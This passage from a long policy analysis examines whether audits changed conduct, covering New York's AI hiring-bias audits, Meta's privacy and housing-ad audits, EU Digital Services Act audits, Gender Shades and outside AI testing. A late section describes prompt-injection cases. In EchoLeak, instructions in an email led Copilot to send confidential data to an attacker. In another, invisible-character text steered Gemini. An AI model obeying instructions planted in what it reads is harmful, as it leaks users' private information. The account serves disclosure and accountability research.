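Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because about half the audits Gerchick and colleagues found contained a low ratio. Those employers may have thought one bad figure for a small group was harmless, or their lawyers may have worried more about breaking the city's law than about lawsuits. The legal risk has also changed since the interviews. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results rather than intent, so employers now have more to fear from private lawsuits than from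 federal investigators.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

Employers were right to think a fine was unlikely. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the city's enforcement agency, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. In her written statement, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said the agency had not received many complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

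The lack of complaints does not show that employers obeyed the law, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone whether the law covers that software. Those who did want to complain had trouble reaching the agency. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

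The State Comptroller's office also repeated some of the city's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies posted their results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

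All 32 companies had published an audit, and researchers had already listed them. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in documents it reviewed, but not how many other employers should have published an audit and didn't. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's office concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it.

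The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits happen every year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It said it saw no evidence of widespread lawbreaking, but it would be unlikely to find any without looking beyond complaints.

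Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the city's enforcement agency in 2026 with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. His plan for AI stresses using existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. But as of late November 2026, the city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144 or changed its rules on audits.

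The threat of enforcement may also lead employers to do some of the checking privately. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Such a review could lead an employer to correct a bad audit, but it could also keep the lawyers' findings from applicants who sue.

### Did any tool change?

There is no well-documented case of an employer or vendor correcting a biased tool because of a Local Law 144 audit. In the clearest change in conduct, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants were no longer evaluated by these tools, but nobody knows whether they were treated more fairly, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

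Auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the law had led some companies to adopt better practices for AI in general. This is plausible, since an employer can't discover a disparity if it has never recorded applicants' race or sex, and preparing for an audit forces it to start recording them. But the auditors sell audits, and the Institute doesn't say how many companies changed or whether their hiring became fairer.

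Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024 to see whether the tools had improved. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and it was often unclear from the reports whether the vendor had changed the software. A better ratio could therefore have come from a fairer tool, a different mix of applicants or a different choice of data.

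New York hardly tried bias audits, so this result doesn't show that they don't work. The city has about 200,000 employers, and researchers found audits from 31 organizations. Most employers never faced a public audit, and those with the worst tools had the strongest reason to avoid one. If the law had covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, and the city had checked for compliance, far more employers would have had to measure what their software does.

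Even with better enforcement, the audit itself would still have been flawed. Employer one in the pooling example could follow every rule and still publish a ratio of 0.96. Employers would also still have had no duty to act on the results, so even with full compliance, the main pressure to fix a biased tool would have come from applicants' lawyers reading the published ratios. Pooled data would often have hidden the ratios those lawyers most needed to see.

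## What did mandatory audits of large online platforms change?

Many New York employers avoided a bias audit by deciding that the law did not cover them. Large online platforms could not do that, because a government order or designation named each company and a regulator received its reports. Meta, formerly Facebook, has been through three such regimes: privacy assessments for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), checks on housing advertisements for the Justice Department, and yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. They differed in what the auditor measured, what evidence the auditor saw, and who could act on a bad result.

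### An opinion based on management's account

PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program under a 2012 FTC order and gave it a favorable report for 2015 to 2017. During that period, in late 2015, Facebook discovered that an app developer had sold Cambridge Analytica user data collected through the app in 2014, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The advocacy group EPIC (2018) says 87 million users were affected. Facebook had chosen PwC itself, in a process the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor, according to the Daily Herald. When the report became public in April 2018, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale, according to Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).

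PwC tested Facebook's privacy program as Facebook had described it. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* quotes PwC's opinion as "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". An honest assessor who works this way can still miss the main danger. Suppose management lists a control requiring every app developer to accept terms that forbid selling data. The assessor samples 50 developers, finds that all of them accepted the terms, and reports that the control works. If management never listed a control for catching developers who break the terms, the assessor has no such control to test.

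The standard was also loose. PwC had to decide whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that users' information was private, and it decided that they did. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued in 2018 that Facebook had not met the order's requirements because it buried users' choices in its settings. Outsiders had little information to judge by. When Facebook (2013) submitted its first assessment, it asked the FTC to keep details of the privacy program confidential as trade secrets. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told reporters that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

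### A new assessor finds gaps

The stricter order that Facebook accepted in 2019 took effect in 2020. It barred assessors from relying mainly on management and let the FTC approve or remove them. According to JD Supra, Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document how it dealt with them. The assessor's reports went to the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board, as the company's privacy chief explained in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021).

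The new assessor, the consultancy Protiviti, was much more critical than PwC. Its 230-page first report found "substantial" shortfalls, although it credited Facebook with a real effort to rebuild the program, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The rule against relying on management probably made Protiviti more critical, but Protiviti also had more to criticize because the program it assessed was larger and only months old.

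In May 2023 the FTC used the assessor's findings to accuse Meta of breaking the order. Its staff said gaps in Meta's privacy program posed "substantial risks to the public", according to Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023), but heavy redactions hid what the gaps were. The agency proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) criticized the plan, saying it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". Meta sued that November to stop the proceeding.

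It is hard to say whether users' data became safer. Protti wrote that the FTC agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of how Facebook protects privacy. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, advocacy groups cited Protiviti's findings as evidence that the order had been ineffective. Neither side's evidence settles the question, because a more honest audit can make a company look worse just as it starts to improve. The audit did affect blame, because Protiviti's report helped the FTC build a case against Facebook, which was paying for the audit.

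### A number for housing ads

The Justice Department gave Meta a narrower task, which was to correct imbalances in who saw its housing ads. The department's 2022 lawsuit alleged that Facebook's software distributed these ads unequally by race and sex. A landlord could aim an ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users, because the software showed it to the people it predicted were most likely to respond. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which estimates who has seen an ad so far, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for further viewers to correct any imbalance.

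The settlement measures the imbalance, or variance, by comparing two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads recently shown to people eligible to see this one, and the other is the group's share of this ad's showings:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the showings and women receive 60%, the variance is half the sum of the two 10-point differences, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of all showings from women to men to remove the gap.

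Meta then had to keep the variance of a certain percentage of housing ads below 10%, and of a smaller percentage below 5%. The targets rose during 2023 and then stayed fixed. For ads with more than 1,000 showings, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) give these figures:

| Ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Target from Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
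|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% variance | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% variance | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

In both periods, Meta also met the four targets for ads shown at least 300 times. Its results improved between the periods, but they are not exactly comparable because in 2023 Meta counted only ads that both started and finished within a reporting period. Meta had built the system before it and the Justice Department announced the targets, which may be why it met all of them at the first attempt.

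### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed and pays the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. A court could settle disputes over what information Meta had to hand over, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's percentages and got exactly the same results every time, which confirmed Meta's arithmetic. It also tested Meta's method on invented users. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and had no data on individual users, so it could do little to check whether the totals were accurate.

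Those tests showed that meeting a seemingly precise target can depend heavily on one choice about how to measure it. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and ZIP codes and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse raised that threshold to 60%, the share of invented ads within the 10% limit fell from 96.0% to 59.5%, leaving aside the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because published work treats anything from 50% to 60% as reasonable. The result comes from invented data, so it doesn't show that Meta's real ads would have missed the targets at 60%.

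The formula allows large shortfalls for small groups. If Black users have an eligible share of 10%, Meta could give them none of an ad's 1,000 showings and the variance could still be just 10%, within the limit. Under the stricter 5% limit, Meta must give such a group at least half its eligible share, but only 61% of the larger ads have to meet that limit for race.

### Outsiders with $20 ads

Guidehouse's figures don't show what would have happened without the new system. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, with a budget of $20 per ad. In each pair, they labeled one ad as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabeled. They aimed the ads at similar audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter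 rolls, which record race and sex.

The system worked by the settlement's measure. In the 18 pairs that tested race, every unlabeled ad had a variance above 10%, and every ad labeled as housing had a variance below 10%. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the labeled ads, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the baseline. But the change in who saw the ads was too large for that to explain. Black users received 60% to 65% of the showings of a hair-product ad when it was unlabeled, and 43% to 44% when the researchers labeled it as housing.

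Meta had also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement set no targets for these ads, and Guidehouse did not check them. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55% to 60% of the showings, not much less than with no label. This comparison covers only one ad and three audiences, but it is unusually direct evidence that an enforceable target changed what a company did. It can't show how much Guidehouse's checks added, since Meta might have met a court-ordered target without them.

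Fewer people saw the ads that Meta corrected. On average, ads labeled as housing reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared. The settlement allows this because variance is calculated from the number of times an ad is shown, not the number of people who see it. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) gives an extreme example in which Meta shows an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance is zero.

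Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it is shown 1,000 times or a million. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta let only the largest 19% of ads miss the 10% limit for race, it could meet the target while leaving 79% of all showings uncorrected. They do not accuse Meta of doing this, but they suggest that Guidehouse check for it. They also tested a simpler remedy, splitting an advertiser's budget equally between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss of viewers came from Meta's design, not from the goal of fairness.

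### Europe's yearly opinions

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks the platform against dozens of duties, from explaining why it removed a post to assessing the risks it creates for elections and public health. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or declines to give one (a "disclaimer"). If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor should recommend measures and a deadline. The platform then has a month to adopt a plan for carrying out the measures, or to justify its refusal and describe what it will do instead.

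A single negative conclusion makes an audit's overall opinion negative, so nearly every platform fails. In the first round in 2024, all 19 audits except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the second round, a year later, 19 platforms failed overall, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

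The results look much better duty by duty. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) puts the share of negative opinions at 11% in the first round and 6% in the second, and the share of fully positive ones at 72% and then 79%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls the trend a "steady improvement". However, its percentages for the three kinds of opinion add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to exclude disclaimers, where auditors decline to judge a duty. If auditors judged 100 duties and found against the platforms on 11, then declined to judge five of those 11 the next year and nothing else changed, the negative share would fall to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, without any platform having improved.

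Some platforms did fix problems. Ernst & Young's audit of Google Play, published by Google (2025), has a separate mark for duties that Google had only partly met before correcting the problem, either during the audited year or under its plan for responding to an audit. This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything New York's bias audits produced, though Google might have fixed some of these problems anyway.

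### Easy duties and vague ones

Auditors were most willing to fail platforms on duties that are fairly easy to check. According to KPMG, common problems in the second round involved terms and conditions, tools for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports. Auditors were much less willing to fail platforms on the law's central and vaguest duties, in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" to public health, elections and fundamental rights.

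Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and consistent paperwork. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, so they did not have to decide whether any particular launch should have had an assessment. The European Commission, by contrast, did act on a particular launch. TikTok had not assessed the risks of a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos before releasing it, so the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU within days.

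The auditors are cautious partly out of habit. Ernst & Young, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits and brought the methods of financial auditing with them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned of this before the first reports appeared. The law also gave auditors few standards to measure platforms against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had set for themselves.

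*From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections and public debate in the platforms' second set of risk assessments. If that is right, a year of audits and recommendations had little effect on the risks lawmakers cared about most.

### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, was the only platform to receive negative opinions on its systemic-risk duties in the first round. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, content moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data practices but never provided it. FTI also criticized X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X treated this only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI thought X should also have considered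 whether leaving the posts up created risk.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. The switch was legal, and regular changes of auditor can protect independence. But BDO belongs to an industry group that had advised auditors to hold back in such cases, so X could expect it to give no opinion. As in Gujarat before the experiment, the audited company was free to choose another auditor.

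Auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had already followed that advice in the first round. The industry group argued that the Commission may hold evidence an auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. If he is right, auditors are protecting themselves from blame by keeping quiet about the platforms that most need scrutiny. One scholar doubts the disclaimers' legal basis. The Commission could forbid them, but as of December 2025 it had not addressed them.

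### The auditors' verdicts and the Commission's

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, months before X published FTI's report, so the audit cannot have prompted the case.

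The fine also did not test FTI's most important findings. The Commission had not yet decided whether X broke its systemic-risk duties, so nobody can yet say whether FTI was right or too harsh. The record on AliExpress is a little clearer. Its first auditor gave no opinion on systemic risk, so the audit did not help the Commission reach its preliminary view in June 2025 that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products.

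These cases are too few to measure how accurate the auditors were, and the Commission tends to investigate platforms it already suspects. But an audit is supposed to give a regulator new information, and the auditors who issued these disclaimers wait for the regulator to decide first.

### What made a difference

Guidehouse, which audited the housing settlement, relied heavily on what the company gave it, as PwC had. PwC worked from management's description of its controls and Guidehouse from management's totals. The housing settlement's advantage was that it set a numerical target, which researchers could test with $20 ads and no access to Meta's records, whereas nobody outside Facebook could have tested PwC's opinion that Facebook's controls gave "reasonable assurance".

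A powerful supervisor also needs a clear standard. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue, far more than the Justice Department's $115,054 penalty. Yet X rejected its auditor's findings on systemic risk, partly by arguing that nobody had settled what the law required. Meta could not make that argument about its housing ads, because it had agreed to the percentages and a court had ordered it to meet them.

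Under that order, Meta agreed to meet the targets until June 27, 2026, when the settlement was due to expire. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of skewed ad delivery published in May, describes the system as still in use. If Meta keeps it running without a target, the weak correction that Imana and colleagues found for job and credit ads may be the best guide to its effect on housing ads.

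## Do public tests by uninvited outsiders change developers' products?

The researchers who bought $20 ads to test Meta's system had no contract with the company, so they had no client to please. A developer can't choose testers like these, limit what they examine or keep their results private, but it is free to ignore them. The best evidence on whether developers respond comes from a 2017 test of face-analysis software.

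### Faces from six parliaments

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three services that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. They were sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for having many women in parliament and a wide range of skin colors. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

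The services guessed correctly for 88% to 94% of all faces, but most of their mistakes involved women with darker skin. The error rates were:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. So the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and whose parliament included many people with lighter skin. The gap remained, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

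On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the three companies their paper with the company names removed. They were following the software security custom of warning a company before telling the public. They named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190.

### Two companies left out of the first test

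In August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test again and added two companies that the first study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| | In the first test? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
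| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Few studies of AI audits come this close to measuring an audit's effect. The researchers tested the same products on the same faces before and after a known date, with other companies for comparison. They had not given anyone the photographs, so the companies could not simply train their software on them, although the paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions.

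Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much they improved without an audit. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, slightly more than IBM's did. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, so some of the progress at the named companies would probably have happened anyway. The researchers also chose the comparison companies non-randomly, adding Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos may therefore have started work on the problem before the second test, which would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

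Even so, the audit very probably made a difference. Three companies released better versions within about six months of the warning, the new versions improved most for the group the study had singled out, and two companies cited the study. Buolamwini and Raji think it helped to name several competitors at once, because none of them wanted to be the last with a bad score.

### Better scores and less harm

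A company can lower its reported error rate partly by choosing which guesses to count. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the guesses in which the software was at least 99% confident. The outside researchers counted every guess and found an error rate of 17%.

The test was also far from the uses that worried people most. It used portraits of members of parliament, who pose in good light, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead police to arrest the wrong person, and the Gender Shades results don't show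 that such arrests became rarer.

More accurate software can even do more harm if the police use it to track innocent people. Collecting data to improve the software can also harm people. IBM built a collection of Flickr photographs to make its software work better on more kinds of faces, without asking the people who had uploaded them for consent.

In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. These decisions could have reduced harm more than any gain in accuracy, but they followed mass protests against racism, so the audit was at most one cause among several. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex.

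### A health algorithm examined from the inside

Most uninvited testers see only what a product does. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could also work out why an algorithm behaved as it did, because a hospital that used it gave them its data (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*). The algorithm scored patients so that health systems could offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses, to those with the greatest needs. The hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of scores for this care. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

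The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white ones. At the score that triggered automatic consideration for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The algorithm had no information about race, but its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

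After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

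That 84% describes a trial version of the algorithm, though it is often quoted as the audit's achievement. When the study appeared, the developer and the researchers only hoped to include the improvement in a future release. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure whether any hospital adopted it or whether more Black patients got a nurse. Still, the developer checked the researchers' work on its own data and helped them look for a remedy, which is more than IBM or Microsoft are known to have done. The researchers had found the cause of the bias and could suggest a specific change, which probably made cooperating easier. They warned that other developers might not be as helpful.

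### A fix at Microsoft and a refusal at Google

Outside tests of newer AI products have had mixed results too. Early in 2025 the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads its user's emails and documents. An attacker could send someone an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. In June it published a security notice, and Aim published its findings, naming the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

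That September another security company, FireTail, told Google that its Gemini assistant would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini misidentify the meeting's organizer. FireTail reported that the trick did not work on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Google declined to change Gemini, saying the trick depended on deceiving users and was not a security bug. Comparison with rivals that performed better may have pushed IBM and Microsoft to act in 2018, but it did not persuade Google.

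Two cases can't show how often developers respond, and published cases probably make them look more responsive than they are, because testers and companies both like to announce fixes. But how each company classified the report seems to have affected its response. Software companies have staff, procedures and often cash rewards for reports of security flaws, but they are less prepared for reports of bias, bad advice or other behavior that doesn't count as a security flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at a 2024 workshop that even security researchers have no settled procedure for disclosing flaws in AI models (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

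### No certificate for the developer

A test like Gender Shades can do almost nothing to shift blame away from a developer. Gender Shades reported error rates but set no pass mark, and no law reduced Microsoft's liability in return for improving its results. A developer can cite a favorable test in court but can't commission one, and a lack of bad results may only mean that nobody has tested the product.

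Injured people will often find these tests more useful. Suppose researchers publish a dosing error in the medical chatbot in March, and a child receives the wrong dose in May. The parents can use the publication to argue that the developer knew or should have known about the danger. If the developer fixes the error in June, American rules of evidence generally prevent the parents from using the repair to prove negligence. The developer therefore has good legal reasons to fix a published fault quickly and little to gain from the test if it does nothing.

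### Access, money and legal risk

Outsiders usually can't see enough to explain what they find. Buolamwini and Raji measured the fall in error rates but couldn't determine the reason, because the companies hinted at better training data without giving details. Evaluators invited by AI companies can see more, but the companies largely set the terms. Obermeyer and colleagues had a rare advantage because a customer was willing to share its records. A chatbot's customers may have nothing comparable to share, because the developer keeps the model and its training data.

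Another problem is that nobody has to pay an outsider to repeat a test, whereas a company that needs a yearly audit pays someone to come back. Obermeyer and colleagues described their work with the developer as unpaid. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) quotes Deb Raji, one of the two researchers behind the second face-analysis test, as saying that outside auditors "are not well supported in their work". A developer that doesn't expect a second test can fix the published examples and leave similar faults alone.

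Testers also take legal risks. Some companies have used lawsuits or anti-hacking laws against outside auditors, according to Raji. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access to computers, and a company may argue that breaking its terms of service makes access unauthorized. The Gender Shades researchers reduced this risk by using the services as an ordinary paying developer would. That is harder with chatbots, because testers often need to provoke behavior that the terms forbid. In a 2024 policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that leading AI companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness. Less than a year earlier, companies had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

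A company can stop a test without suing by closing the tester's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that researchers had to either wait for approval from access programs that didn't reply or test without it and risk losing their accounts. Nobody knows how much research these risks prevent. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger, who coordinates an industry group on hacking policy, said that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests that advocates had few.

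### A safe harbor for testers

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the tester followed established practice for disclosing flaws. Companies would also promise not to close a tester's account over such research. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

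A safe harbor protects only the tester. If a tester discovers that the medical chatbot gives adult doses to children, it stops the developer from suing the tester, but the parents of an injured child can still sue the developer.

The main practical difficulty is that a researcher trying to get a model to give instructions for a cyberattack looks much like a criminal doing the same. A company that promises never to close a researcher's account must tell the two apart, possibly before the researcher has reported anything. One solution is to approve researchers in advance, but this gives the company back some of its power to choose who tests its models.

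So far, supporters of legal protection for outside testers have mostly won voluntary promises. In 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, introduced a safe harbor for AI research. Companies that join promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if others sue them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, and Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it on when to publish.

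Federal protection is narrower. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but researchers can't enforce that policy in court, and it doesn't stop companies from suing. It also may not cover tests for bias or harmful advice. In October 2024 the government refused to exempt research on AI "trustworthiness" from the copyright law against breaking digital locks, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the refusal's effect is limited, because the Copyright Office explained that common methods, such as using prompts to get around a model's safeguards, do not by themselves break that law. On October 28, 2026, the Copyright Office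 issued its proposed rules for the next round of exemptions.

Legislators have shown little interest in protecting outside testers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review by the security-research project disclose.io, covered ten state bills on frontier AI, four of them already law. As of August 2026, none contained a safe harbor for good-faith security researchers who use frontier models, and where the bills protected "good faith", the protection did not cover independent testing. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also had no provision for security research. Draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology does recommend that developers offer outside safety researchers a safe harbor, but the guidance is voluntary.

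Even a complete safe harbor would not give testers access to training data or pay for their work. Raji has proposed that the Federal Trade Commission arrange access for auditors certified by an independent board. That would let outsiders examine far more than they can now, but the board would decide who counts as an auditor. Buolamwini, who was a graduate student when she tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++, might not have qualified.

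## Do outside evaluators change what frontier AI companies do?

An AI company can show invited evaluators unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems that uninvited testers could not reach. But the company chooses the evaluators, limits what they may publish and can decide not to invite them back. Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their offices only in the autumn of 2026, so most of the evidence comes from earlier arrangements that kept evaluators at a greater distance.

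Those earlier evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. It also wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the planned release version. The evaluators often had little time. METR had relatively little to test o3 and a sister model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

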